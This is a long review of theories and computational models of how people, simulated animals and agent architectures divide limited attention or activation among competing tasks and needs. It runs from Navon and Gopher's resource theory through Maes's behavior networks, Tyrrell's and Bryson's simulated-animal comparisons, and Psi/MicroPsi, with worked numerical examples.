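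Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, combined such curves with microeconomics. They compared a person doing two tasks to a farmer who divides land, labour and fertiliser between corn and rice. A task's demand is the amount of resources needed to reach a given standard of performance, so it rises with both the standard and the task's difficulty. The supply equals the demand or the total available, whichever is smaller. When the total is too small to meet both tasks' demands, the best combinations of performance a person can reach form a frontier called the "performance operating characteristic".

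Suppose a person has ten units to divide between tasks x and y. Each task earns 10 points per unit for its first six units and nothing after that. An even split earns 50 points on each. A split of 6 and 4 earns 60 and 40. A split of 8 and 2 earns 60 and 20, which wastes two units because x has become data-limited.

In Navon and Gopher's model, a person chooses the point on the frontier with the highest utility. If the person values points on x twice as much as points on y, the best split is 6 units for x and 4 for y, which gives a utility of 2 × 60 + 40 = 160. Dividing the units in proportion to importance, 2 to 1, would give about 153, and putting everything into x would give 120. The person changes the split whenever another would give a higher utility.

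The best split also depends on how the tasks combine. A pianist, for example, can't make up for a failure in the left hand's part by playing the right hand's part better. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, point out that deliberating about where to direct the mind uses the same resources that the person is trying to direct, so much of the allocation must be automatic.

### One pool or several

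Two studies gave evidence against the idea that all tasks draw on one pool. If they did, interference between two tasks should depend only on their combined demand. In 1968 Lee Brooks asked people to go through a sentence or the outline of a block letter from memory, classifying each word or corner as they went. They answered by speaking or by pointing to a printed "yes" or "no". Speaking was slower than pointing for the sentence but faster for the letter. If pointing simply used more of a common pool, it should have been slower in both cases. In 1972 Allport, Antonis and Reynolds reported that pianists could sight-read music while repeating aloud the speech they heard through headphones, with little loss in either task.

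Kahneman had allowed for such results by accepting that tasks also interfere when they need the same mechanism at once. He thought a full theory would have to include limits on both total capacity and individual mechanisms. Navon and Gopher proposed that each mechanism has its own capacity, which a person can divide between tasks in varying proportions. In their theory, two tasks interfere to the extent that they need the same capacities, and a person can do both as well as either alone if they share none.

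When tasks need the same resources in different proportions, each successive transfer from one task to another brings a smaller gain. Navon and Gopher imagine a farm where picking eggplants takes five labourers per tractor and harvesting potatoes takes one. Moving a tractor and its driver from potatoes to eggplants gives the eggplant pickers more machinery than they can use well. People can sometimes avoid competition for a resource by changing how they do a task. For example, a reader who also has to remember a list may look at the page more often, and so rely less on memory for the text.

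A theory with several resources fits more results, but it is also harder to refute. A shared resource would explain why two tasks interfere, while separate resources, or a data limit on one task, would explain why they don't. A flat stretch of the frontier is also ambiguous. Norman and Bobrow took it to mean that a task had reached its data limit, but Navon and Gopher replied that the task may only be short of a resource that the other task doesn't use and so can't give up.

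Navon later applied this objection to the whole approach in *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984). The title refers to a folk tale in which a traveller makes soup from a stone and the ingredients that villagers add. Navon argued that many effects attributed to limited resources were equally likely without them. Two streams of speech, for example, could garble each other without using up any resource. Tests that vary both a task's difficulty and the resources available to it looked more decisive, but he showed that they work only under severe constraints. He was willing to tolerate some circularity in a concept that predicted a wide range of results, but suggested that resources might be "excess baggage" if they did not.

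The idea may also have owed something to the limited computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which *A summary of resource theories from a behavioral perspective* (Sanders, 1997) identifies as its main source. Jameson (1997) defends the idea for a narrower purpose, arguing that software designers who estimate the demands on a user's mind can keep the concept while taking the criticisms into account.

### Alternation without a shared budget

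One pattern that a shared budget seems to explain is that people move from one activity to another even when nothing around them changes. John Atkinson and David Birch had already explained this without a budget in *The Dynamics of Action* (1970). Each activity has a tendency, T, whose strength changes over time. In the form given by Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, the rule is:

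change in T = F − cT while the person is doing the activity

change in T = F while the person is not doing it

F is the instigating force, the situation's push toward the activity. The term cT is the consummatory force, the rate at which doing the activity satisfies the tendency. Eating chocolate cake has a larger c than eating peanuts. A tendency keeps growing for as long as something instigates it and the person doesn't act on it. Once the person acts on it, it settles at F/c, where the two forces balance. The strongest tendency controls behaviour, so the rule is winner-take-all.

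Suppose someone is at home with a book and a bowl of snacks. Reading has an F of 2 and snacking an F of 1, and c is 0.5 for both. The tendency to read starts at 7 and the tendency to snack at 4. Satisfaction begins only in the second step of each bout, since the first few mouthfuls reduce hunger only a little.

| Step | Activity | Tendency to read afterwards | Tendency to snack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
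| Start | | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | reads | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | reads | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | reads | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 4 | snacks | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 5 | snacks | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | reads | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 7 | reads | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 8 | reads | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 9 | snacks | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| 10 | snacks | 9.8 | 5.5 |

The person reads for three steps, snacks for two and starts again, although F and c never change. Nothing passes from one tendency to the other. Both tendencies rise in steps 1, 4, 6 and 9, and their sum goes from 11 at the start to about 17 after step 6. The activities compete only because the person does one at a time, so alternation is not evidence of a shared budget. If snacks were out of reach, the tendency to read would settle at 4 and the person would keep reading.

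Without the delay before satisfaction sets in, Revelle explains, the model "chatters", meaning that an activity starts and then stops almost at once because the tendency it has just displaced is still growing. Atkinson and Birch added delays to prevent this. Revelle's own version gives actions some inertia and lets each one suppress the others, much as Marshall and colleagues later did with hunger and thirst.

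The model resembles Lorenz's tank but adds the missing rule for choosing between two open valves. Also, a tendency stays level unless something instigates it, whereas Lorenz's tap runs all the time. Atkinson and Birch also gave the person tendencies not to act, which build up to a ceiling. The tendency they block has no ceiling and eventually exceeds them, so inhibition delays an activity without preventing it. Revelle's Personality Project course notes, *Achievement Motivation and Test Anxiety*, give the example of a classroom with an authoritarian teacher, where lifting the inhibition releases what has been "bottled up".

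Like Lorenz's model, this one has difficulty with food put straight into the stomach, which would leave the tendency to eat unchanged unless the modeller also lowered F. In the table, a switch becomes more likely the longer a bout has lasted, but this was not the case for Richman and colleagues' mice. Revelle reports that simple versions of his model also fail to reproduce a pattern in people. As discussion groups get larger, extraverts do a larger share of the talking and introverts a smaller one.

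### A fixed total of activation in ACT-R

ACT-R, a computer model of the mind developed by John Anderson and colleagues, does contain a fixed budget. Its memory consists of small packets of information called chunks, each with an activation. When the program needs a memory, it retrieves the matching chunk with the highest activation, provided that this is above a threshold. Leaving out random noise, the activation of chunk i is:

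A_i = B_i + Σ W_j S_ji

B_i is the chunk's base level, which is higher for chunks that the program has used often or recently. The sum runs over the items j in the current goal. S_ji is the strength of the association from item j to chunk i, and W_j is the share of attention that item j receives. The program splits a fixed total of attention, W, usually 1, evenly among the items.

Suppose the program has to remember what Anna drinks. The chunk that stores this has a base level of 0.5 and an association of strength 2 from "Anna", and the retrieval threshold is 1.2. If "Anna" is the only item in the goal, it receives all of W and the chunk's activation is 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, so retrieval succeeds. If the goal also holds three unrelated items, "Anna" receives a quarter of W and the activation falls to 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0, so retrieval fails. If all four items had associations of strength 2 with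 the chunk, the activation would be 2.5 again, so a crowded goal impairs retrieval most when its items are associated with different memories.

W is a flow, since retrieving a memory doesn't use it up. The items in the goal share a fixed total of W, but the activations of the chunks have no fixed total.

Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996) were the first to examine in detail how a memory load affects performance in this model. They asked people to hold a string of digits in mind while solving an equation. Making either task harder worsened performance on both, as expected if both tasks draw on the same W.

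People may also differ in W. Someone with a W of 1.6 would give "Anna" 0.4 in the crowded goal, for an activation of 1.3, and would remember the drink. Lovett, Reder and Lebiere (1997), in *Modeling Individual Differences in a Digit Working Memory Task*, applied this to a task in which people read strings of characters aloud while remembering the last digit of each. They varied only W from person to person, and this was enough to reproduce the individual differences. However, a free parameter for each person makes it easier to fit the data. Lovett, Daily and Reder (2000), in *A Source Activation Theory of Working Memory*, ran a stronger test by estimating W once for each person and using it to predict that person's performance across several tasks. This goes some way towards answering Navon, because predictions based on a resource measured in one task can turn out to be wrong in another.

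The equation doesn't fit the results of a 2016 reading study, *When High-Capacity Readers Slow Down and Low-Capacity Readers Speed Up*, which varied the distance between words that belong together in a sentence. The standard ACT-R equations predict that a greater distance slows readers down, especially those with a small working memory. Readers with a small working memory sped up instead, and no setting of the parameters could reproduce this. The researchers tentatively suggest that when activation is too low, people give up on the retrieval early, which takes less time than completing it.

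### Activation as the strength of a goal

W divides attention among the contents of one goal, but it doesn't determine which goal a person pursues. Nagashima, Nishikawa and Morita (2024), in *Modeling Task Immersion based on Goal Activation Mechanism*, use activation to select the goal as well. Their model stores its goals as chunks and repeatedly retrieves the one with the highest activation. The main goal is to keep a circle on a moving line. A second goal, with a lower base level, is to answer a prompt that appears about every 50 seconds. Another ACT-R model, by Yang and Stocco, represents effort as the activation of a goal.

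When the model detects the prompt, it adds a reminder to the contents of its current goal. The reminder supports the second goal and takes a share of W from the items that support the main one. This narrows the gap between the goals, and random noise can then be enough to make the model answer.

Arousal works against this because it multiplies the activation of both goals but doesn't change the noise. If the activations are 5 and 4, noise has to make up a difference of 1. If arousal multiplies both by 1.5, they become 7.5 and 6, and the same noise has to make up 1.5. Like Hull's drive, arousal adds more to the stronger goal, so the second goal is less likely to take control even though its activation has risen. The model therefore keeps attending to the line and answers late.

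Nagashima and colleagues compared the model with people who did the task online for half an hour, 24 on an easy, slow course and 39 on a hard, fast one with a score to beat. On the easy course, people answered the prompts faster as the session went on, and the model's answer times had a correlation of 0.8 with theirs under one of two parameter settings. On the hard course, people were slower on average and did not speed up. The model was slower and more variable there too, but its minute-to-minute answer times had a correlation of at most 0.1 with theirs, and under one setting it missed more than half of the prompts. The researchers didn't measure anyone's arousal, so they can't rule out that people answered late because the hard course kept them busy.

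## Activation energy in simulated animals, 1989 to 2000

In the late 1980s some researchers in artificial intelligence began building simulated animals and small robots that had to look after several needs at once while the world around them changed. Existing programs were poor at this. Traditional planners were slow because they worked out a whole sequence of actions before taking the first step, and the newer "reactive" systems responded quickly to their sensors but had no goals. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted one program that could react quickly and do some planning. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) described a network in which possible actions excite and inhibit one another until one is active enough to be carried out.

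### How Maes's network chooses an action

The network consists of modules, one for each thing the agent can do. Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, gives the example of a robot that can pick up a board. The module for this has a list of conditions (the board is within reach and the hand is empty), an add list of things it should make true (the board is in the hand), and a delete list of things it should make false (the board is within reach and the hand is empty). It also has an activation level. A module is "executable" when all its conditions hold.

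On each cycle, activation enters the network from the situation and from the agent's goals. A condition that is true adds activation to the modules that have it as a precondition. A goal, such as having the board sanded, adds activation to the modules that have it on their add lists, in proportion to the goal's current strength. Goals the agent has already achieved take activation away from modules that would undo them.

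The modules then change one another's activation. Sanding requires a board in the hand, so while the hand is empty, the sanding module sends activation back to its predecessor, picking up the board. If picking up the board is executable, it sends activation forward to its successor, sanding. Once the board is in the hand, sanding takes activation away from putting the board down, which Maes calls a conflicter because it would remove a condition sanding requires. A module doesn't lose activation by sending it to another.

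Next, the program rescales all the activation levels so that their mean returns to a fixed value. It then looks for executable modules above a threshold, runs the one with the highest activation, and resets that module's activation to zero. If it finds none, it lowers the threshold by 10% and repeats the whole cycle.

This example uses invented numbers to show one cycle for an animal with three modules, which are eating, drinking and walking. The animal is standing at a pool, can see food some way off, and is hungrier than it is thirsty. Walking to the food would take it away from the water, so drinking inhibits walking. Eating sends its full activation back to walking, and the other two links carry half.

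| | Walk to food | Eat | Drink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| From the situation | +5 (food in sight) | 0 | +5 (water within reach) | |
| From the goals | 0 | +9 (hunger) | +6 (thirst) | |
| From other modules | +10 from eating, −5 from drinking | +5 from walking | 0 | |
| Sum | 20 | 24 | 21 | 65 |
| Rescaled to a mean of 10 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 30 |

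Eating has the highest activation level but cannot run, because the food is out of reach. With a threshold of 9, walking and drinking both qualify, and the animal drinks. With a starting threshold of 11.5, neither qualifies in the first two cycles. By the third, the threshold has fallen to 9.32, walking has risen to 9.45 and drinking has fallen to 9.26, so the animal sets off for the food. The extra cycles give activation from hunger more time to reach the walking module through the eating module. This is why Maes describes the threshold as a way to trade speed for thoughtfulness.

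### What the fixed total does

Rescaling keeps the network's total activation fixed, at 30 units in the example, so it works as a budget. If thirst added 11 instead of 6, drinking would finish the cycle at 11.1 instead of 9.7, and walking and eating would lose about 1.5 between them, even though the food and the animal's hunger hadn't changed. Only the actions share this budget, since the goals of hunger and thirst can both grow without taking anything from each other. A larger share brings a module closer to the threshold and gives it more influence over its neighbours. The budget doesn't run down, because after the program resets the winning module, the next rescaling restores the total.

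Conserving activation doesn't change which module is ahead in a given cycle, because rescaling multiplies every level by the same factor. It does affect how much the past counts. If the mean were 100 instead of 10, new inputs of 5 to 9 would have little effect compared with the activation left over from earlier cycles, and the animal would be slow to change its plans. Maes uses the mean to balance inertia against quick adaptation.

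The right amount of inertia can be hard to find. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (Rhodes, 1995) extended the network to longer tasks, with five or even ten steps between a goal and its satisfaction. When an action failed, the agent often had too much inertia and repeated it forever. With less inertia, it often wavered between two solutions. Rhodes also describes "dog in the manger" modules. For example, a module for pounding a nail might keep the agent's attention on a hammer when none is available, which prevents other modules from using a different tool.

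A designer has to choose five numbers: the mean, the threshold, and the weights given to goals, to the situation and to conflicts. Maes found these very difficult to set by trial and error in some cases, and built a second network of the same kind whose actions adjust the numbers in the first.

Later versions did not need the fixed mean. Dorer (2004) controls inertia with a separate parameter and interprets a module's activation as a kind of expected utility for its behaviour. On that reading, spreading activation is a rough way to calculate which action has the highest expected utility, and the modules have no budget of activation to divide.

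### Tyrrell's simulated world

Tyrrell tested Maes's network against four other mechanisms in a simulated world that he programmed for the purpose. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* lists the six problems that a small male animal faces there. He has to find water and three kinds of food, and escape from cats and birds of prey. He has to avoid cliffs, poisonous food, extreme temperatures and wandering herds. He has to groom himself, and sleep in his den at night, when he is blind. He also has to find, court and mate with females, and approaching an unreceptive one is dangerous. He usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to him. Rearing up to look around helps, but takes time and makes him easier to see.

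Tyrrell scores each animal by the number of times it mates in its life, which he calls its genetic fitness. Animals that live longer tend to mate more times.

The mechanisms included Maes's network and Lorenz's tank. The drive model, which goes back to Hull, gives control to whichever need is strongest. In the rigid hierarchy, as in Tinbergen's, a single winner at each level passes activation to the level below. The last mechanism, a hierarchy by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton, keeps every need active until the final choice of action. Tyrrell called this a free-flow hierarchy and extended it.

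Each mechanism controlled the animal for 6,600 lives across four versions of the world, the original and three altered ones. The first altered version changed how well the animal could see at different times and places. The second tripled the noise in his sense of location and halved the map he could remember. The third made him more likely to carry out the wrong action and changed how much energy his actions used and how conspicuous they made him.

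| Mechanism | Standard world | Altered vision | Poorer navigation | Altered movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's tank | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

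Luck strongly affects the result of a single life. For the free-flow hierarchy, the standard deviation across lives was 6.63, nearly as large as the average. With so many lives, though, the averages are accurate to within a few tenths. The free-flow hierarchy's lead over the drive model is far too large to be chance, while the gap between the drive model and the rigid hierarchy is too small to be meaningful. The size of the lead also varies between worlds. With altered vision, the free-flow hierarchy's results are hard to distinguish from the rigid hierarchy's.

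### Reservoirs that drift and activation that divides badly

For Lorenz's drinking tank to be useful, Tyrrell had to choose filling and draining rates that kept its level in step with the animal's real shortage of water. He could do this for the start of the animal's life, but later the animal knows where the good pools are and finds water more easily, so the same rates no longer fit. A world with differently placed pools also needs different rates. Even after he capped some of the tanks and stopped them filling while the animal slept, the animal did fairly badly.

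The drive model avoids this because it measures the shortage itself at every step. Lorenz's version had the advantage that it tended to stay with one kind of behaviour for a while. But a tank is an odd way to represent danger, because an animal's need to avoid a cliff depends on how close the cliff is, not on how long it has been since the animal last avoided one.

Tyrrell traced the main fault in Maes's network to the way activation from the goals reaches the modules. Hunger activates the module for eating directly, but activates the modules for finding food only through the eating module. As activation spreads, the program also splits a goal's contribution among all the modules that can achieve the goal, then divides each module's share by the number of items on its add list.

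If hunger sends out 12 units of activation and the animal has a separate module for eating each of three foods, each module receives 4. An equally strong thirst sends all 12 to the single drinking module. The animal will therefore favour water only because it has fewer ways to drink than to eat. If the designer removes the division, modules with many links gain an unfair advantage because they collect activation from every link. Tyrrell tried many settings and concluded that no set of division rules would balance the competition in all circumstances.

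The route through eating creates another problem, which also appears in the three-module example. Eating and walking excite each other, so the activation of both rises over successive cycles, but drinking is not part of such a loop. Without the activation that walking sends to eating, drinking would have stayed ahead however long the network ran. Tyrrell found that this feedback made the network poor at choosing an act that satisfies one need immediately over an act that only leads towards satisfying another.

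He also listed faults that these may have masked. The network's sensors are binary, so a faint sign of food has the same effect as a strong one if both exceed the cut-off. Because the program resets the winning module's activation to zero, an animal that has just taken a bite becomes less likely to take another, even while standing in the food. Modules without conditions, such as the one for looking around, don't receive the activation that true conditions supply.

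### Compromise actions

The drive model and the rigid hierarchy did much better, but both give control to one need and shut out the others. They therefore can't choose a compromise, an action that serves several needs fairly well without being the best for any one of them.

Suppose an animal has a cliff to its north and food to its west. For avoiding the cliff, it rates north at −10, east and west at 4, and south at 6. For getting food, it rates west at 5 and everything else at 0. If the cliff is more urgent, an animal that considers one need at a time goes south and gets no closer to the food. An animal that considers both needs adds the ratings, which gives 9 for west and 6 for south, and goes west. Tyrrell compares this second animal to a prime minister who hears every department's view of every option, instead of letting the most important department choose.

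In a free-flow hierarchy, the most successful mechanism in the experiment, each need passes activation down to all the actions that might serve it. Stimuli such as food to the north multiply the activation along the way. The animal performs the action that receives the most activation, and no need is excluded before that choice. Activation does not come from a fixed budget, so the need for food can support moving north, moving west and eating at the same time, and more activation for one action does not mean less for another.

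The design needed substantial changes before it succeeded. Tyrrell's first version added up the activation reaching each action. Because so many needs supported moving, the animal always moved and never ate, drank or mated. It scored zero, worse than Maes's network.

He then added two penalties. One reduced an action's activation in proportion to the delay before its expected benefit, and the other in proportion to the risk that the benefit would never come. An animal heading for a remembered pool, for instance, might never reach it if a predator turned up on the way. At first the penalties were so severe that a starving animal would not approach food it could clearly see. In the third version, which scored 8.31, he made them milder and changed how an action combines its inputs, so that the strongest inputs for and against it count separately from the sum.

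These repairs brought the mechanism closer to calculating expected utility, with a discount for outcomes that are far off.

Tyrrell improved the winning design until it worked, which complicates the comparison. He adjusted the others too, but he admits that Maes had specified her network more precisely, which left less room for favourable interpretation. To guard against unfairness, he traced each failure to a central feature of the mechanism. His extended design met all fourteen of his requirements for a good mechanism, with some doubt about whether it persists long enough with one activity. But he arrived at many of these requirements by watching the same mechanisms fail in the same world.

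### Maes's reply

Tyrrell (1994) repeated the case against the network in a journal article. In the same year, Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, objected that Tyrrell had compared the mechanisms on only one benchmark environment and task. She argued that nobody can call one mechanism better than another without describing the agent and its surroundings. For example, an agent should look further ahead if its mistakes have serious consequences. An agent with noisy sensors needs some inertia, so that a single wrong reading doesn't make it drop what it is doing.

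Tyrrell's four worlds are only a partial answer to this, because they all contain the same animal with the same problems. The size of the winner's lead varied between worlds, which supports Maes's point, but her own network came last in all four. Tyrrell's claim was specifically about animals with many needs and many possible actions, and he noted that Maes had reported good results on problems more like planning.

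Maes also conceded that Tyrrell and another researcher, Bruce Blumberg, had shown that complex agents with many goals and actions benefit from more structure than a flat network provides. She called it unfortunate that her own network could use only true-or-false sensor data. But she criticized the hierarchies because their designers must build them by hand and tune many parameters.

### Bryson's animal with a fixed order of priorities

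Joanna Bryson, then also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that an animal must consider all its needs at once. She compared an animal controlled by Tyrrell's own code for the free-flow hierarchy with one controlled by her system, Edmund, in the same world. Edmund keeps a ranked list of drives, each with a trigger, and selects the highest one whose trigger is on, without spreading or dividing activation. Fleeing comes first, then mating, then going home if it is late. Some drives switch off for a few cycles after they have run, so that lower-ranked drives can run.

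Bryson's first version of the animal only pursued females and mated. It lived for less than half a day on average, yet it scored slightly more than 2, about eight times as much as Maes's network. Bryson then added other behaviours one by one, watched the animal die and corrected the causes. For example, it had been freezing in front of cats and wandering so far that it couldn't find its den at nightfall. She also tried random combinations of six thresholds over 4,400 lives, and the best combination raised the animal's average score by 25%.

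| World | Usual food: free-flow | Usual food: Edmund | Scarce food: free-flow | Scarce food: Edmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.09 | 9.12 | 4.77 | 8.17 |
| Altered vision | 3.61 | 4.02 | 2.46 | 3.56 |
| Poorer navigation | 8.16 | 9.67 | 4.56 | 10.79 |
| Altered movement | 13.38 | 11.23 | 12.53 | 10.74 |

With the usual amount of food, Edmund was ahead in three worlds and behind in one, and its overall lead was not statistically significant. With scarce food, it was clearly ahead overall, though it still lost in the world with altered movement. Oddly, in the world with poorer navigation, Edmund mated more often when food was scarce than when it was plentiful.

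Edmund was also much simpler than the free-flow hierarchy. It had 26 thresholds, most of them set to one of four standard values, while the hierarchy had 339 nodes and 264 weights. Bryson argues that this simplicity matters more than letting every need influence each decision, because the hardest part of making an intelligent agent is finding a design that works, and an agent that ignores some of its information is easier to design.

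Bryson's comparison favours her system in some ways, as Tyrrell's had favoured his. She acknowledges the advantage of having a target to beat. She also tuned Edmund in the simulator where she tested it, and Tyrrell had not designed his hierarchy for a world with little food. She removed the one case of compromise she recognised, but when Edmund's animal chased a female, it still considered cliffs and other animals when choosing its direction. This is much like the animal that goes west to get food and avoid the cliff.

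Her result is still a problem for the idea that a creature must divide some quantity among its needs. Edmund handles the same six problems with a ranking and a set of triggers. It allocates all its attention to one drive at a time, and no drive builds up a share that it could use up or lose.

### Fitness as the common currency

In all of these designs, someone has to decide how much hunger should count against how much danger. Tyrrell and Bryson did this by adjusting weights, priorities and thresholds until the animal mated more often. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, two British behavioural ecologists, had argued in 1986 for a more principled method. On their view, an animal should value every act in one common currency, which is its fitness, or expected future reproduction, given its present state. In a standard notation, the value of act a for an animal in state x at time t is:

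value(a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′, t + 1)

The sum runs over the states x′ that the animal might be in at the next moment. P is the probability of each state if the animal takes action a, and V is the number of offspring the animal can expect from then on if it always chooses well. V is zero for a dead animal. A biologist can calculate V by starting at the end of the breeding season and working backwards. The formula is the one for expected utility, with fitness as the utility.

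Suppose an animal can either rest in safety or look for food, with a 10% chance of being killed by a predator while it looks. If its reserves are so low that it will starve without a meal, it can expect no offspring from resting. If a meal would let it survive and have 4 offspring on average, it can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from looking for food, so it should look. If its reserves are good, it can expect 4 offspring if it rests and 4.1 if it eats and survives. Allowing for the predator, looking for food then gives about 3.7, so it should rest. The animal takes the risk only when it is hungry, as it would with a hunger drive, but the calculation contains no separate drives for hunger and fear, and no resource for them to share.

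Needs measured on a common scale can still differ in how much they affect fitness. On the 0-to-1 scale that Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues use, which gives extra weight to dangerous extremes, a hunger of 0.5 may not reduce an agent's number of offspring as much as a cold of 0.5. Measuring the needs by their effects on fitness shows how to weigh them against each other and when those weights should change, for instance late in the breeding season, when an animal has less future reproduction to lose.

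The common-currency argument concerns what an animal should do, not how its brain does it. Calculating V for Tyrrell's animal would be a huge task. Ten levels for each of six needs already give a million combinations, before counting the positions of predators, food and females, and the animal would also have to know all the probabilities. Animals could instead have evolved simpler mechanisms, such as drives or fixed priorities, that usually lead to much the same choices.

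Tyrrell likewise defines the problem of action selection as maximising expected future genetic fitness, and treats activation as one means of doing so. According to Bryson, he regarded his extended hierarchy as nearly optimal, but her animal scored more than twice as high as his in one of the worlds with scarce food. Neither set of results includes a score for an animal that always chose the best action, so they rank the mechanisms but don't show how far each falls short of the best possible fitness.

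## Complete agent architectures with needs and attention filters, 1994 to 2026

The simulated animals of Maes, Tyrrell and Bryson decide what to do next without looking far ahead. An agent that makes longer plans has a further problem, because new needs arise while it is planning. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, noted in 1967 that most computer simulations of human thought had a single top-level goal, while people nearly always act from several motives at once. Later designers gave their agents many needs but only one limited reasoning process, and had to decide which need it should serve.

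### Insistence, importance and urgency

Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman, at the University of Birmingham, studied this problem in an imaginary nursery for robots, which they describe in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991). Robot babies wander between play areas surrounded by ditches. A baby can fall into a ditch, run out of battery, become ill, or get hurt by other babies when an area is crowded. Simple robot nannies watch the babies and report problems to a "nursemaid", a stationary machine outside the nursery that makes plans and sends the nannies instructions. The nursemaid receives more reports than it can consider.

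Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish three properties of a motive. Its importance is how much achieving the goal matters, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Its urgency is how gains and losses depend on time. An agent trying to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left at a quarter to five, while a student whose paper is late may lose five points a day. Its insistence is its tendency to get the agent to consider it. Insistence is a rough estimate of importance and urgency, which the agent must compute very quickly because a careful estimate would use up the reasoning capacity the agent is trying to protect.

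A filter then blocks any motive whose insistence is below a threshold. The threshold rises while the nursemaid is planning for something important and urgent, and falls afterwards.

In the specification, the insistence of a low battery depends only on the remaining charge. A dead robot has a fixed, high insistence because its body makes nearby babies more likely to fall ill. Suppose the threshold is 7 (an invented number) while the nursemaid is planning how to rescue a baby from the edge of a ditch.

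| Report | Importance | Time left | Insistence | Passes at 7? | Passes at 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead robot in area 2 | moderate (illness may spread) | an hour | 8 | yes | yes |
| Baby with a low battery | high (the baby will die) | ten minutes, as the charger is far away | 4 | no | yes |
| Baby old enough to leave | low | no limit | 2 | no | no |

The dead robot interrupts the rescue but the low battery doesn't, although the battery is more important and more urgent. The formula for the battery's insistence leaves out the distance to the charger. If the rescue ends soon and the threshold falls to 3, the nursemaid will deal with the battery in time. Otherwise the insistence will keep growing as the charge falls, but it may not pass 7 until it is too late to get the baby to the charger. In Beaudoin and Sloman's own scenario, the nursemaid similarly overlooks a baby with a low charge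 while it is busy with another low battery and a missing baby.

When a motive passes the filter, the nursemaid estimates its importance, its urgency and the resources it would require in more detail, and may still postpone or reject it. The nursemaid also has to schedule its own thinking. When a baby is about to fall into a ditch, for instance, it should skip estimating how long planning will take.

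The motives compete for the nursemaid's planning, which is a flow. Insistence is not a share of that flow, since any number of reports can have an insistence of 8, and a rise in one does not lower the others. The threshold protects the planning. Norman and Long, in *Alarms*, proposed another quick mechanism for focusing an agent's reasoning on the few goals that are relevant at the time.

Beaudoin and Sloman also deny that an agent can always measure its goals on one scale, as an expected-utility maximiser does. One goal may serve a person's concern for health and another their concern for friendships, with no common unit for comparing them. If there were such a unit, they argue, people's rankings of their goals would be transitive (anyone who ranked A above B and B above C would rank A above C), and they are not. But inconsistent rankings do not rule out a single scale, because people could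 also produce them by misjudging amounts on it. Beaudoin and Sloman's own design also relies on a common scale in one place, since the filter compares reports about batteries, injuries and corpses only by their insistence, which is a single number.

*Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) uses the design to interpret emotions, especially "perturbance", a partial or total loss of control over attention. This can happen because a motive can keep getting through the filter after the agent has decided to set it aside. Grief is a natural example. On the filter account, a mourner can still reason as much as before but thoughts of the dead person keep interrupting, whereas Freud's mourner has no libido to spare.

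In 1991 Beaudoin was still turning the nursemaid specification into a program. He developed the theory further in his 1994 doctoral thesis. The 1996 paper describes the architecture as an early stage in a longer search and does not claim that human minds contain it.

### Psi and MicroPsi

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, built a theory called Psi around needs with set levels. Joschka Bach, a computer scientist, turned it into an agent architecture called MicroPsi, which he described in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). Some needs are physiological, such as fuel and water. Others are cognitive, such as certainty (being able to predict what will happen) and competence (being able to do something about it). There is also a social need for affiliation.

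Dörner pictures each need as a leaking tank. When the level falls below its set point, the gap produces an urge, which signals the size of the shortage to the rest of the agent. Unlike Lorenz's tank, Dörner's holds what the animal needs, so food put straight into the stomach would end the urge to eat.

An urge becomes a motive when the agent connects it to a goal, such as reaching a particular pool. A motive's strength depends on the size of the urge and on how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed, and the strongest motive becomes the leading one. To prevent constant switching, the agent adds a bonus, called the selection threshold, to the strength of the current leading motive.

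Suppose an agent has an urge to eat of 0.6 and an urge to drink of 0.55, with a 0.8 chance of success for each. Multiplying urge by chance of success gives strengths of 0.48 for eating and 0.44 for drinking, so the agent eats. Each bite lowers the urge to eat by 0.1. Without a threshold, the strength of eating drops to 0.40 after one bite, and the agent goes to drink. With a threshold of 0.15 added to the strength of the current goal, eating counts as 0.55 after one bite, 0.47 after two and 0.39 after three, so the agent takes three bites before it goes to drink.

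If the threshold is too high, the agent will keep eating while its thirst becomes dangerous. *Improved animal like maintenance of homeostatic goals via flexible latching* describes a remedy for simulated animals that needs little computation. The agent normally stays with its current goal until it detects a potentially relevant interruption, and then it reconsiders its priorities. This resembles Beaudoin and Sloman's filter, since a quick check determines when the agent makes the slower comparison.

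Psi also has modulators, which are settings for how the agent thinks and acts while it pursues the leading motive. The selection threshold is one of them. Arousal makes the agent faster at processing information and readier to act. The resolution level determines how much detail the agent includes when it perceives, remembers and plans. Another controls how often the agent checks its surroundings.

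The agent derives these settings from its needs rather than choosing them by reasoning. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) gives simple formulas for its own version of the modulators. Arousal is the sum of the urges. Resolution is the overall urge minus the urgency, so an agent with an overall urge of 0.8 and a whole day to find water (urgency 0.1) has a resolution of 0.7 and plans carefully. If the pool will dry up within minutes (urgency 0.7), resolution is 0.1 and the agent sets off with a rough plan.

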